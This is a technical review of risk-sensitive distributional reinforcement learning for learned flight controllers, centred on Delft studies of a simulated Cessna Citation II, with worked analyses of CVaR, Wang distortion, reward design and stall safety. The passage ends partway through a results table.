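# Evaluating risk-sensitive reinforcement learning for flight control and other safety-critical control

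## What a risk-sensitive learned flight controller is

A risk-sensitive learned flight controller is software that moves an aircraft's control surfaces using a rule learned by trial and error in a simulator. It is trained with reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program acts, receives a numerical score and adjusts its behaviour to score better. The controller is risk-sensitive because its training objective takes into account the spread of outcomes or the worst outcomes, as well as the average.

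Engineers normally design a flight controller by building an accurate mathematical model of the aircraft from computation, wind-tunnel measurements and flight tests. They then use the model to derive control laws for a set of operating conditions fixed in advance. This is expensive, and the laws can fail outside those conditions. Researchers use learned controllers to try to avoid both problems, and add risk sensitivity to try to make those controllers safer.

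The main fixed-wing examples come from two Delft University of Technology studies. *Risk-sensitive Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Flight Control* (Seres, Liu and van Kampen, 2023) trains risk-averse controllers for a simulated Cessna Citation II, a small business jet. *Uncertainty-Driven Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Flight Control* (Homola, Li and van Kampen, 2025) uses the same aircraft to test RUN-DSAC, an algorithm that can either favour or avoid uncertain outcomes. Both papers call their approach model-free, meaning that the learning algorithm does not use the equations of motion. However, the simulator is a validated high-fidelity model, so the promised saving in modelling effort has not yet been demonstrated.

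### The inner loop, angle of attack and stall

In flight control, an outer loop turns a desired altitude or heading into a desired attitude, and an inner loop brings the aircraft to that attitude. The inner loop controls pitch (the angle of the nose above or below the horizon), roll (the bank of the wings) and sideslip (the angle at which the air meets the aircraft from one side). The target for sideslip is zero. The inner loop moves the elevator on the tail, which mainly changes pitch; the ailerons on the wings, which mainly change roll; and the rudder, which swings the nose left or right. The motions interact, so a banked turn also disturbs pitch.

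In both Delft studies, the controller receives seven numbers: the errors in pitch, roll and sideslip, the three rotation rates, and the angle of attack. It outputs three control-surface deflections, within about 15 to 22 degrees in either direction. The simulation runs at 100 steps per second, and a separate loop handles thrust. The controller observes only part of the aircraft's state, because its inputs omit airspeed and altitude, which both change how strongly the control surfaces affect the aircraft.

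Angle of attack is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Up to a critical value, a larger angle gives more lift. Beyond that value, the airflow separates from the upper surface of the wing, lift falls, drag rises, and the aircraft stalls. Seres and colleagues treat near-stall flight as hazardous because it may lead to loss of control.

Pitch and angle of attack are easy to confuse, but a controller can track pitch perfectly while the aircraft approaches a stall. If the controller holds the nose steeply up for a long time, the aircraft slows and its path through the air drops below the direction of the nose. The angle of attack then grows while the pitch stays at the commanded value.

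### State, action, reward, policy, return

In reinforcement learning, the state is the situation at one moment, represented here by the seven numbers. The action is the set of three deflections. The policy is the rule that maps states to actions, and it eventually controls the aircraft. The reward is a score after each step.

The reward in these studies is a penalty for tracking error. At each time step, the reward function scales the absolute errors in pitch, roll and sideslip, caps each at 1, and returns minus their average, which lies between −1 and 0. A pitch or roll error reaches the cap at 30 degrees, and a sideslip error, which has four times the weight, at 7.5 degrees. The formula does not include stall or angle of attack. Homola and colleagues add three limits: altitude must be at least 100 metres, pitch within 60 degrees and roll within 75 degrees. Crossing one ends the training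 flight and brings a penalty of two points for every time step left, twice the worst possible tracking penalty for those steps. These limits stand in for the flight envelope, the range of speeds, attitudes and loads within which the aircraft can fly safely, but none of them restricts angle of attack.

The return is the discounted sum of rewards from a given moment onward:

Z = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

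The discount factor γ is slightly below 1, so later rewards count for less. Seres and colleagues set it to 0.99 and Homola and colleagues to 0.98. The discount applies at every step, so at a hundred steps a second, a penalty two seconds away keeps about 13 per cent of its weight with γ at 0.99 and less than 2 per cent at 0.98. A stall that follows half a minute of slowly falling airspeed has almost no effect on the return at the start of that period, when the controller could most easily prevent it.

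The future is uncertain, so the return has a probability distribution. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest mean return and ignores the rest of the distribution.

### Actor, critic and quantiles

Soft actor-critic (SAC), the standard algorithm that both studies use as their baseline, trains two kinds of neural network together. The actor is the policy. The critic estimates Q(s, a), the mean return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. Under the Bellman equation, the value of a state and action should equal the immediate reward plus γ times the value of the next state and action. Training adjusts the critic to reduce any difference between the two sides, then shifts the actor towards actions with high estimated values.

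SAC also rewards entropy, or variety in the choice of action, so that the actor keeps exploring. It trains two critics and uses the lower estimate, because a single critic tends to overestimate the value of actions. During training, the actor samples its actions from a bell curve. After training, it uses the centre of the curve, so the finished controller always produces the same output for the same input.

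*DSAC* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2020) introduced distributional soft actor-critic (DSAC), which replaces the critic's single number with an estimate of the whole return distribution. The critic learns quantiles of this distribution, such as the 10 per cent quantile, which a tenth of returns fall below. To learn that quantile, the algorithm compares its current estimate with sampled targets and applies a penalty nine times as large when a target is below the estimate as when it is the same distance above. The estimate therefore settles where a tenth of the targets lie below it. Each target is the immediate reward plus γ times a quantile estimate for the next step, so the critic builds its distribution partly from its own earlier estimates.

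The Delft controllers use the critic from *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2018). This critic takes any fraction between 0 and 1 as an input and returns the matching quantile. To train it, Seres and colleagues sample 8 fractions, and Homola and colleagues sample 32.

### From a distribution to a single number

An actor still needs one score per action. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) identifies the need for a principled way to turn the distribution into a scalar objective that encodes an attitude to risk. A rule that does this is called a risk measure.

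If two actions have the same mean return but one has a wider distribution of returns, a risk-neutral objective scores them equally, a risk-averse objective scores the narrower one higher, and a risk-seeking objective scores the wider one higher. When the means differ, a risk-averse objective may favor a more predictable action with a lower mean return. *Estimating Risk and Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Clements, Van Delft and colleagues, 2019) gives a small example with a simulated agent that can reach its goal by two routes. One runs along a cliff edge, where wind may blow the agent off, and has an average return of 4.8. The other is sheltered and always returns 4. A risk-neutral agent takes the cliff edge, and a sufficiently risk-averse agent takes the sheltered route.

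Three risk measures recur in the literature on flight. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average return over a stated worst fraction β of cases:

CVaR(β) = E( Z given that Z ≤ q(β) )

where q(β) is the β-quantile of the return. With β = 0.1 it is the mean of the worst tenth. Everything above the cut-off drops out, which makes CVaR hard to estimate precisely, as Ma and colleagues point out, because only a fraction β of the data bears on it.

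RUN-DSAC uses the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation:

E(Z) + μ · SD(Z)

Homola and colleagues call the version with negative μ Conservative and the one with positive μ Risky. The standard deviation is computed from the critic's quantiles and includes outcomes that are better than expected as well as worse. The multiplier μ starts at −1 or +1 and shrinks linearly to zero over the first 125 of 250 training episodes. Both versions optimise the plain mean for the second half of training, so "Conservative" and "Risky" describe how the controllers began to learn.

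Seres and colleagues use the Wang distortion, a device from insurance pricing:

Ψ(τ) = Φ( Φ⁻¹(τ) + ξ )

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal curve. The algorithm draws a fraction τ uniformly between 0 and 1, converts it to a position on the normal curve, adds ξ, converts the result back to a fraction, and takes the critic's quantile there. The action's score is the average of many such quantiles. Negative ξ shifts the fractions towards bad outcomes and is risk-averse, positive ξ is risk-seeking, and zero gives the mean. Seres and colleagues chose ξ = −0.5 for their risk-averse controllers. At that setting, a draw of 0.5 gives the 31st percentile instead of the median, and the worst twentieth of the distribution gets about an eighth of the weight. Unlike CVaR, the Wang distortion still gives good outcomes some weight.

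The sign convention for the Wang parameter differs between papers. Ma and colleagues apply the same formula to the weights on the quantiles, whereas Seres and colleagues apply it to the fractions they sample. A positive parameter is risk-averse for Ma and colleagues, so their Wang(0.75) corresponds to ξ = −0.75 in the convention Seres and colleagues use.

The measures are nearly equivalent when returns follow a bell curve. The Wang score is then exactly the mean plus ξ standard deviations, and CVaR at 10 per cent is the mean minus about 1.75 standard deviations. The risk-averse setting of Seres and colleagues and the initial Conservative setting of Homola and colleagues then apply the same kind of penalty, but the Conservative penalty is twice as large. The measures differ more when the distribution is skewed, as it is when flights usually go well but very occasionally go terribly.

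In DSAC, the risk measure affects only the actor's training objective. The critic still learns the undistorted return distribution. After training, the actor flies the aircraft alone, and Seres and colleagues acknowledge that their controller no longer uses the return distribution. The controller is therefore a fixed policy that was trained to be risk-averse. It does not estimate the current risk during flight, and an operator cannot make it more risk-averse in bad weather. *Risk-Conditioned Distributional Soft Actor-Critic for Risk-Sensitive Navigation* (2021), a study of mobile robots, notes that DSAC learns one risk setting at a time and proposes a variant that takes the setting as an input, so that it can be changed without retraining.

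"Risk" here means an unfavourable distribution of returns. Théate and Ernst (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive Policy with Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, note that risk is hard to define in general because it depends on the problem, and they take it, as a working assumption, to mean the worst achievable returns. A hazard in aviation is a state or event that can lead to harm, such as a stall, however the reward function scores it.

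### Randomness in the world and ignorance in the learner

A return distribution can be wide for two reasons. One is aleatoric uncertainty, which is randomness in the world, such as gusts, sensor noise, or the effect of quantities the controller cannot observe. More training does not remove it. The other is epistemic uncertainty, which arises when the learner has too little data about a situation and can be reduced with more data.

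DSAC's critic targets only the first kind. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) argues that such a critic learns a distribution over outcomes, which does not measure uncertainty about the mean, and that an agent that explores as if it did can make arbitrarily bad decisions. In practice, the estimated distribution contains some of both kinds. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Exploration* (2019) shows that the two are hard to separate partway through learning, and that the share due to ignorance shrinks as samples accumulate.

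Clements and colleagues separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty by considering many critics, all consistent with the same data, that each estimate every quantile. The epistemic part is the variance between the critics' estimates of each quantile, averaged over the quantiles. The aleatoric part is the variance of the single distribution produced by averaging the critics together. The two add up to the total variance. The spread of a single critic's quantiles, which RUN-DSAC uses, is therefore a biased estimate of the randomness in the world. Clements and colleagues approximate the calculation with two networks. In their cliff example, an agent that relied on the raw spread took longer to find the safe route and fell more often during learning than one that used the separated estimate. *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025) uses the same decomposition with a larger ensemble.

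Seres and colleagues write that whether the critic's uncertainty comes from the environment or from its own parameters is "not pertinent to the safety of control and decision making", because a careful controller should avoid both unexplored and erratic states. That goal is reasonable, but it relies on the critic producing a wide distribution wherever data are missing. Seres and colleagues expect high uncertainty near the stall, for example, partly because training rarely goes there. Nothing in the training procedure ensures this. The quantile penalty acts only on states and actions in the training record, and elsewhere the network extrapolates and can just as well produce a narrow distribution. The remedies also differ, since a lack of data calls for collecting more or restricting where the aircraft may fly, while gusts call for a safety margin.

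### Three kinds of spread

Papers in this field often report that a method reduces variance. At least three quantities go by that name.

The spread across training runs is the variation among controllers trained with the same algorithm but different random seeds, and it indicates how reproducible the training is. The spread across flights is the variation in one finished controller's performance when it is flown many times in varying conditions. *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) defines separate metrics for these two, with a CVaR version of each to measure performance in the worst training runs or the worst flights. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) makes the same separation in cyber defence. The third quantity is the standard deviation of the critic's estimated return distribution for one state and action. It is a prediction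 inside the training software, so it would have to be compared with the returns of actual flights before being trusted.

The spread in performance across training runs and the spread across flights can change independently. One algorithm might yield ten nearly identical controllers that all behave erratically in gusts. Another might fail to converge in half its runs but occasionally produce an excellent controller. An airline flies one frozen policy, so the spread across runs mostly concerns the developer, who can discard the failures. For the people on board, the spread across flights is what matters, and how bad the worst flights are matters more than how widely flights vary.

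Seres and colleagues do not distinguish between the three. They trained ten controllers of each type and report the standard deviation of the returns after convergence as σ[Z], using the same Z that denotes the critic's distribution. They treat a reduction in this figure as evidence of both more stable learning and greater robustness to randomness in the environment. A comparison between training runs supports the claim about stable learning, but testing robustness requires repeated flights of a single controller under disturbance. Homola and colleagues give means and standard deviations over "ten independent evaluations", which could mean either ten training runs or ten flights.

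### Tracking error, and what is in dispute

An earlier thesis, *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Flight Control* (Seres, 2022), separates learning performance (how quickly and steadily training succeeds) from tracking performance (how closely the finished controller follows commands). Tracking is usually measured by the normalised mean absolute error (nMAE), where lower is better. Homola and colleagues compute it over 80-second test flights. They divide the pitch and roll errors by the peak size of the commands in the test and the sideslip error by a fixed range of −5 to 5 degrees, then express the average absolute error as a percentage. If the pitch commands peak at 20 degrees, for example, an average pitch error of 2 degrees counts as 10 per cent.

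The measure is sensible for comparing controllers in ordinary manoeuvres, but it barely reflects brief emergencies. Over an 80-second flight, one second of pitch error as large as the biggest command adds only 1.25 percentage points to the pitch component. The measure also counts any departure from the command as error. If the commanded pitch is higher than the aircraft can sustain, a controller that keeps the nose lower and avoids the stall gets a worse nMAE.

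Whether a controller of this kind belongs in an aircraft depends on the answers to three questions. Is a risk tendency that improves average control also safe, given that the reward contains no term for stalling? How would one measure safety when the events of interest are rare and the convenient numbers are average errors and standard deviations over ten runs? And what would an assurance standard, the rulebook a certification authority uses to judge airborne systems, require a developer to show about a control law that nobody wrote by hand?

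## Theory: what optimising a risk measure guarantees and what it leaves out

Some theorems support risk aversion by showing that, under narrow conditions, minimising a risk measure is equivalent to preparing for an adversarial disturbance or a wrong model. If this equivalence held for a learned flight controller, a developer could choose a risk tendency and know in advance how much modelling error the controller would tolerate. However, the Delft controllers meet few of the theorems' conditions.

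### Exponential cost and robust control

The oldest of these links uses the exponential, or entropic, risk measure. For a cost C, which is a return with its sign reversed, and a risk parameter θ above zero, the measure is

(1/θ) · log E( exp(θC) )

The exponential inflates large costs, so a larger θ gives the high-cost tail more influence. For small θ, the measure is approximately the mean cost plus θ/2 times the variance (Enders, Harrison and Schiffer, 2024, *Risk-Sensitive Soft Actor-Critic for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning under Distribution Shifts*).

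Control engineers apply it to linear systems with quadratic costs and Gaussian noise, under the name linear exponential quadratic Gaussian (LEQG) control. A single step is enough to see the connection with robust control. Suppose the tracking error would be a in still air, a gust w with variance σ² adds to it, and the cost is ½h(a + w)². Working out the Gaussian integral gives

(1/θ) · log E( exp(θ · ½h(a + w)²) ) = ½ha² / (1 − θhσ²) + a term that does not depend on a

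If an opponent replaces the random gust and chooses w to maximise the cost minus a penalty of w²/(2θσ²), the maximum is ½ha² / (1 − θhσ²). This is the same expression, so a controller that minimises one objective also minimises the other. *On the Convergence of the Iterative Linear Exponential Quadratic Gaussian Algorithm* (2019) proves the equivalence over many steps, with the controller choosing the inputs and the opponent choosing the disturbances.

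In this formula, the guarantee holds only while θhσ² is below 1. At 1, the expected exponential cost becomes infinite and the objective can no longer rank controllers. The many-step version has a similar limit on θ times the noise variance, and the limit is lower when disturbances affect the cost more strongly.

Below that limit, the LEQG objective implicitly bounds the H∞ norm of the control loop, according to *Policy Optimization for H2 Linear Control with H∞ Robustness Guarantee* (2019). This norm is the largest factor by which the loop can amplify the energy of a disturbance, and a bound on it keeps the loop stable under model errors up to a known size. *Mixed H2/H∞-Policy Learning Synthesis* (2023) states that LEQG imposes the bound for linear systems that do not change over time and have additive noise. *Regret Bounds for Episodic Risk-Sensitive Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2024) explains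 that H∞ design considers the worst case, whereas LEQG assumes a probability model for the noise and a chosen degree of risk aversion.

These results do not transfer directly to the simulated Citation, because its dynamics are nonlinear, its control surfaces reach their deflection limits, and its reward is a clipped absolute error rather than the quadratic cost the theorem requires. The Delft studies also use different risk measures from the one in the theorem.

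A more general result does not need linearity. *Risk-Sensitive Stochastic Optimal Control on Positive Cones* (2026) points to the Donsker–Varadhan formula, which rewrites the exponential measure as a search over alternative probability models Q:

(1/θ) · log E( exp(θC) ) = the largest value, over all Q, of [ mean cost under Q − (1/θ) · relative entropy of Q from the original model ]

Relative entropy measures how far Q departs from the original model. It is infinite if Q gives positive probability to an event that has zero probability under the original model, so the search excludes any such Q. The formula therefore protects against changes in the probabilities of events the simulator can produce, but not against events it cannot produce.

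Enders and colleagues built a version of SAC around the exponential measure. They derived its learning rule using two approximations, one for θ near zero and one for a discount factor near 1, so the exact guarantee does not apply to their algorithm. They tested it on a grid-world abstraction of problems from operations research. It performed better than ordinary SAC when conditions shifted after training, and no worse in the training conditions. A stronger entropy bonus, which needs no risk measure, gave even more robustness but worse performance in the training conditions.

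### CVaR as a budget for a hostile model

Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015) prove a similar result for CVaR in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*. In their setting, an opponent multiplies the probability of each transition in the simulator by some factor. The altered probabilities must still add up to 1, and the product of the factors along any possible flight may not exceed η. The worst average cost the opponent can then cause equals the CVaR of the original cost at level 1/η. When η is 10, lowering the average cost of the worst tenth of flights is therefore the same as lowering the average cost under the worst model the opponent can create.

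*Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) gives a small example in which a system moves to a bad state with probability 0.1 and a better one with probability 0.9. An opponent with a budget of ten can make the bad state certain. The mean cost is then 10, which is the 10 per cent CVaR of the original system. Making the bad state certain uses the whole budget, so the opponent cannot make later steps on that path any worse. Chow and colleagues stress this limit because it makes CVaR much less pessimistic than methods that allow the worst to happen at every step.

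The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions and bounded costs, and it applies to the CVaR of the total cost over the whole trajectory. An aircraft has continuous states, but a fine enough grid could approximate them, so I would not put much weight on the finite-state condition. The multiplication of probabilities matters more. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (Godbout and Durand, 2025) observes that multiplying can only change the probability of events whose probability is already above zero.

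This matters for the Citation controllers because their training flights differ mainly in the random sequence of commands and the random part of the actor's own actions. Both studies simulate ideal sensors and start their flights from the same steady condition, at 2,000 metres and 90 metres per second. Homola and colleagues introduce gusts, sensor noise, ice and a jammed rudder only when they test the finished controllers. The opponent in the theorem could therefore give the controller an unusually hard run of commands, but could not put ice on the wings. If a risk-averse controller copes better with ice, that is an experimental finding that CVaR theory does not explain.

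The Wang distortion has a similar interpretation when its parameter is negative, but its budget is larger for rarer events. At ξ = −0.5, the budget is about 2.5 for the worst 5% of outcomes and about 8 for an event with probability 1 in 100,000.

RUN-DSAC's initial Conservative objective, the mean minus one standard deviation, is not a monetary risk measure as defined by Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023) in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*. Their definition requires monotonicity, meaning that an option that never does worse must never score lower. A gamble that returns −100 in 99 cases out of 100 and 0 in the other never does worse than a certain return of −100, yet it scores about −109, because the lucky case raises the standard deviation more than it raises the mean.

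Some experimental evidence supports the link between CVaR and robustness. Singh, Zhang and Chen (2020), in *Improving Robustness via Risk Averse Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, trained simulated walking robots at several CVaR levels and then added random noise to their actions. On the two-legged BipedalWalker task, risk-averse training did better than risk-neutral training at every noise level. Of the other two tasks, one had the best results with training on the worst 90 per cent of returns, and the other with training on the worst half. Both settings are less risk-averse than the worst 5 or 10 per cent usually meant by tail risk. The test was also favourable because the robots had already explored with Gaussian noise on their actions during training.

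### Applying a risk measure at every step

The CVaR theorem concerns the total cost of a whole flight, whereas DSAC's actor applies the risk measure at each state in its training data, to the distribution of returns from that moment onward. Under CVaR or the Wang distortion, this difference can change which action is best. It does not under the mean, because an action that is best on average from the current state is also part of the best plan from the start.

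Suppose that one flight in ten meets strong gusts and that every other flight returns −50. In the gusts, the controller can track loosely, which returns −100 four times in five and −400 otherwise, or hold firm, which always returns −200. Before take-off, the worst tenth of flights are exactly the gusty ones, so the 10 per cent CVaR is their average return. That is −160 for loose tracking and −200 for holding firm, so loose tracking is better. Once the aircraft is in the gusts, the 10 per cent CVaR of loose tracking falls to −400, while that of holding firm is still −200, so holding firm is better. A controller that recalculates the CVaR at each step therefore holds firm, which gives the flight as a whole a CVaR of −200 instead of −160.

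With the same numbers, the ranking also reverses under the Wang distortion that Seres and colleagues use. Before take-off, loose tracking scores about −79 and holding firm about −83. In the gusts, loose tracking scores about −210 and holding firm about −200.

Researchers call this time inconsistency. They distinguish static risk, which applies the risk measure once to the total return from the start, from dynamic risk, which nests one risk measure inside another at each step. Dynamic risk is consistent over time, but its pessimism compounds quickly. Taking the worst tenth of outcomes at each of two steps leaves the worst hundredth, and a flight controller that takes a hundred steps a second adds a hundred levels of nesting every second.

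*Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Policies* (Lim and Malik, 2022) shows that the standard way of choosing actions from a learned return distribution, which applies a fixed risk measure at each step, can converge to a policy that is optimal for neither static nor dynamic CVaR. *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures* (2025) makes the same point about distributional methods that use other risk measures, and cites DSAC among them. The abstract of the journal paper by Ma and colleagues describes DSAC as optimising "the risk-related objective", which is true of each training step but does not establish that DSAC optimises risk over the whole flight.

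A developer who wants the controller to hold firm in the gusts and recalculate during the flight gives up whole-flight CVaR as the objective, and with it the theorem about hostile models. I have some sympathy with that choice, because a sensible pilot might also hold firm, and a controller that recalculates may be safer than one that sticks to a plan made on the ground.

A controller that optimised static CVaR would also need more inputs. *Beyond CVaR* (2025) notes that the best policy may depend on everything observed so far, and *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026) lists several proofs that policies based only on the current state are insufficient. The Citation controllers receive seven numbers about the present moment and no record of the flight so far.

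There are two well-known ways to add the missing information. The first gives the controller its running total of rewards. This works in principle, but the aircraft could then respond differently to the same gust depending on how well it had tracked commands a minute earlier, which seems hard to defend to a regulator. The second, which Chow and colleagues proposed alongside their theorem, tracks how much of the opponent's budget remains.

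The second method is not a reliable way to choose policies. Hau and colleagues found a counterexample with a single decision step, and greater numerical precision does not fix the error. The calculation in effect lets the controller choose an action after seeing how the opponent has changed the probabilities, whereas a real controller has to choose first. Godbout and Durand add that the calculated value is never below the policy's true CVaR and can be above it, so any error makes the controller look better than it is. The original theorem about hostile models still holds, and the calculation remains valid for a fixed policy that ignores the budget. But the optimality claim went unrefuted for eight years, and other researchers built on it, including for the motion planning of automated vehicles. I take this as a reason to check a risk-averse controller's worst outcomes by flying it, even when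 its training algorithm comes with a proof.

### Three controllers and a rare crash

Even a controller that optimised its risk measure perfectly could be unsafe, and a small example shows how. It needs the Wang value of a normally distributed return with mean m and standard deviation s. The u-quantile of such a return is m + s · Φ⁻¹(u). The Wang distortion replaces a uniform fraction τ with u = Φ(Φ⁻¹(τ) + ξ), so the quantile becomes

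m + s · (Φ⁻¹(τ) + ξ)

When τ is uniform between 0 and 1, Φ⁻¹(τ) follows the standard normal curve and averages zero. The score is therefore m + ξs.

Suppose controller A has a mean score of −100 and a standard deviation of 20, while controller B has a mean of −95 and a standard deviation of 40. These scores are undiscounted totals for a 30-second episode, close to the −118 to −149 that Seres and colleagues report. B has the better mean, but at ξ = −0.5 A is better, scoring −110 to B's −115. The order changes at ξ = −0.25. So far the risk measure is trading a little average performance for consistency, as its users want.

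Controller C returns −90 on every flight except one in 100,000, when it crashes and returns −3,000. That is the worst possible tracking score for a 3,000-step episode.

| Controller | Mean | Mean minus half the standard deviation | Wang, ξ = −0.5 | 5% CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −100 | −110 | −110 | −141 |
| B | −95 | −115 | −115 | −178 |
| C | −90.0 | −94.6 | −90.2 | −90.6 |

C has the best result in every column, but it crashes about once per 100,000 episodes of 30 seconds, or once every 833 flight hours. The target in aviation rules is closer to one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

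The hostile-model theorem explains the last column. At the 5 per cent level, the opponent's budget of 20 lets it raise the chance of a crash from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 5,000, which lowers C's score by only 0.6 points. Even with more risk aversion, A has the better CVaR only when it is calculated over roughly the worst 1 in 3,000 flights, and the better Wang score only when ξ is beyond about −2.2. Penalising the standard deviation never puts A ahead, because C has both the highest mean and the smallest spread. RUN-DSAC's initial Risky setting puts C last, but only because C is so consistent when it doesn't crash.

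A developer could increase the penalty for a crash. For A to have the better 5 per cent CVaR, the penalty would have to be about 256,000 points, or 85 times the worst tracking score. For A to have the better mean, it would have to be about a million points.

The exponential measure does much better here. With θ at 0.003, it ranks A above C and adds less than one point to A's mean cost. That would be a good argument for the measure if the true probabilities were known, but both Delft studies train for 250 episodes. If the controller behaved like C in all of them, the chance of seeing a crash would be only 1 in 400. Without a crash in the data, C looks like a constant −90 under every risk measure, however large the crash penalty.

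### What the Citation reward counts

The rewards considered so far at least penalise a crash, but the reward in the Citation studies has no term for a stall, the hazard of most interest there. The analysis here uses the reward as Homola and colleagues print it, with each scaled error clipped between −1 and 1. The limits in the 2023 paper are −1 and 0, which are probably a misprint, because they would remove the penalty for holding the nose below the commanded pitch.

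The penalty stops increasing once the pitch error exceeds 30 degrees or the sideslip exceeds 7.5 degrees. An aircraft with its nose 35 degrees from the command receives the same pitch penalty as one that has tumbled to 90 degrees, and reducing the larger error doesn't improve the reward until it falls below 30 degrees. Clipping the penalty keeps one large error from dominating the training data. But it also compresses the part of the return distribution that separates poor tracking from loss of control, which is the part a risk-averse objective is supposed to use.

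When errors are below the clipping limits, stalling can give a higher reward than flying cautiously. Suppose the commanded pitch is higher than the aircraft can sustain. A cautious controller that keeps the nose 25 degrees below the command loses 0.28 points a step. A controller that pulls up, stalls, and oscillates with an average pitch error of 10 degrees loses only 0.11 points a step if roll and sideslip stay on target. With a discount factor of 0.99, the steady return is about −28 for the cautious controller and −11 for the one that stalls.

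On these invented but plausible numbers, risk aversion would not reverse that choice. Discounted tracking returns lie between −100 and 0. Among all distributions in that range with a mean of −11, the Wang distortion gives the lowest score to the one that returns −100 in 11 per cent of cases and 0 in the rest. At ξ = −0.5 that score is about −24, still better than the alternative's −28, so no estimate of uncertainty, however pessimistic, would make stalling the worse option. The risk-averse controller of Seres and colleagues nevertheless held back in a simulated approach to the stall, a result supported only by the experiment itself.

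Homola and colleagues penalise the controller for leaving the flight envelope, which helps with some hazards. The penalty is twice the worst tracking loss over the remaining time, so the controller can never gain by ending a bad flight early. Without it, a crash would stop the tracking penalties and could score better than flying on. They report that the limits guided the agents towards desired behaviour and made learning more efficient.

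The penalty is a rather arbitrary measure of danger, though. For the same violation of the envelope, it falls from 5,800 points one second into an episode to 200 points one second before the end. It also misses most stalls, because an aircraft can stall well within the limits on pitch and roll. The aircraft is also unlikely to reach the altitude limit, since it would have to descend from 2,000 metres at an average of 63 metres per second for the full 30 seconds.

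Discounting then shrinks the penalty's influence on earlier decisions. A departure with 20 seconds left incurs a penalty of 4,000 points. With a discount factor of 0.98, that penalty is worth less than 0.2 points five seconds before the departure, so at that point it matters less than a steady pitch error of a third of a degree.

### How far sampled quantiles reach into the tail

There is also a numerical limit. Seres and colleagues estimate the Wang score of an action by averaging 16 sampled quantiles. A sample falls among the worst 1 in 1,000 outcomes when

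Φ( Φ⁻¹(τ) − 0.5 ) ≤ 0.001, which means τ ≤ Φ(−3.09 + 0.5) ≈ 0.0048

The chance that at least one of 16 samples falls in the worst thousandth of the distribution is 1 − (1 − 0.0048)¹⁶, or about 7 per cent. In the other 93 per cent of evaluations, the score includes no sample from that region. Risk-neutral sampling would reach it in only 1.6 per cent of evaluations, so the distortion helps. For outcomes as rare as C's crash, the figure is about one evaluation in 750.

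This is less serious in practice because training repeats the evaluation many times. A single update uses 4,096 samples from a batch of 256 states, and about 20 of those samples come from the worst thousandth. Over a whole training run, the tail does affect the actor's updates, though noisily.

In the extreme lower tail, the policy is trained on the critic's estimate of the return. The critic samples its own training fractions uniformly, 8 for each state, so only about 2 of the 2,048 fractions in an update fall in the lowest thousandth. More importantly, 250 flights contain very little information about the worst flight in 1,000, and there is only a 22 per cent chance that they include such a flight. They supply 750,000 time steps, but steps from the same flight share most of their future, so they are not independent evidence about rare outcomes. The critic's value for the 0.001 quantile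 is therefore mostly an extrapolation from more ordinary returns. Drawing more samples from the critic would only smooth the average of these extrapolated values.

### When a bad return can stand in for a hazard

A simple inequality shows what it would take for the tail of the return to say something about safety. Suppose that rewards are never positive, as in the Citation tracking task, and that every flight containing the hazard returns −L or worse. If a fraction p of flights contain the hazard, and p is below β, then the worst β of flights must average −L · p/β or lower. Rearranging gives

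p ≤ β · |CVaR(β)| / L

For controller A, with a 5 per cent CVaR of −141 and a crash penalty of 3,000 points, this bound guarantees at most about one crash in 425 episodes, which is valid but weak. For the same CVaR to guarantee at most one crash in a billion flight hours, the crash penalty would have to be about 850 billion points.

The inequality depends on L, and the Citation reward does not give a useful L for stalls. L has to hold for every flight that contains the hazard, including one where the aircraft stalls briefly but still tracks its commands quite well. Such a flight may score better than a safe flight in which the controller did not follow an impossible command. L is then close to zero, and the bound does not limit the number of stalls.

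The reward must give every hazardous flight a much lower return than any safe but imprecise one, and the penalty must come soon enough after the decisions that caused it that discounting doesn't make it negligible. The simulator must produce the hazard about as often as it occurs in the real world. CVaR must be calculated from the finished controller's actual flights, because the critic's estimate of the tail can be too high or too low. If the safety argument relies on the training method, that method must optimise the risk of the whole flight, which DSAC is not known to do.

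It may be easier to constrain safety separately from the return. Théate and Ernst start from a limit on the probability that the return falls below some minimum, and acknowledge that maximising their risk-based score is not exactly equivalent to enforcing that limit. They also describe Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic, an algorithm that learns a separate distribution of accumulated safety costs and constrains the CVaR of that distribution. For the Citation, the safety cost could be the time spent above the critical angle of attack. A stall would then count towards the constraint however well the aircraft was tracking, but the controller would still need to encounter enough stalls in training to learn how likely they are.

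## Simulation near the stall: risk-averse against risk-neutral controllers

The claim that risk-averse training makes a learned flight controller safer for a business jet comes from one simulated manoeuvre. Seres and colleagues commanded a Cessna Citation II to hold its nose 45 degrees above the horizon, which it cannot do for long. A risk-neutral controller responded with more elevator and stalled, while a risk-averse one limited its elevator input and kept climbing. They conclude that avoiding uncertainty "inherently increases the safety" of learned flight control. Homola and colleagues cite this study, alongside an earlier quadcopter study, as showing that risk-sensitive policies make learned flight control safer.

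### Ten controllers of each type

Seres and colleagues trained ten SAC controllers, ten risk-neutral DSAC controllers and ten risk-averse DSAC controllers with a Wang parameter of ξ = −0.5. Each controller trained for 250 episodes of 30 seconds, about two hours of simulated flight, following random sequences of smoothed steps in pitch and roll. The learning curves levelled off within about 25 minutes. To discourage abrupt control movements, training penalised the actor when its output changed sharply between consecutive steps or differed between two nearly identical states. The simulator included a conventional yaw damper. Seres notes in the earlier thesis that this makes the task easier.

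| | SAC | Risk-neutral DSAC | Risk-averse DSAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean return | −149 | −122 | −118 |
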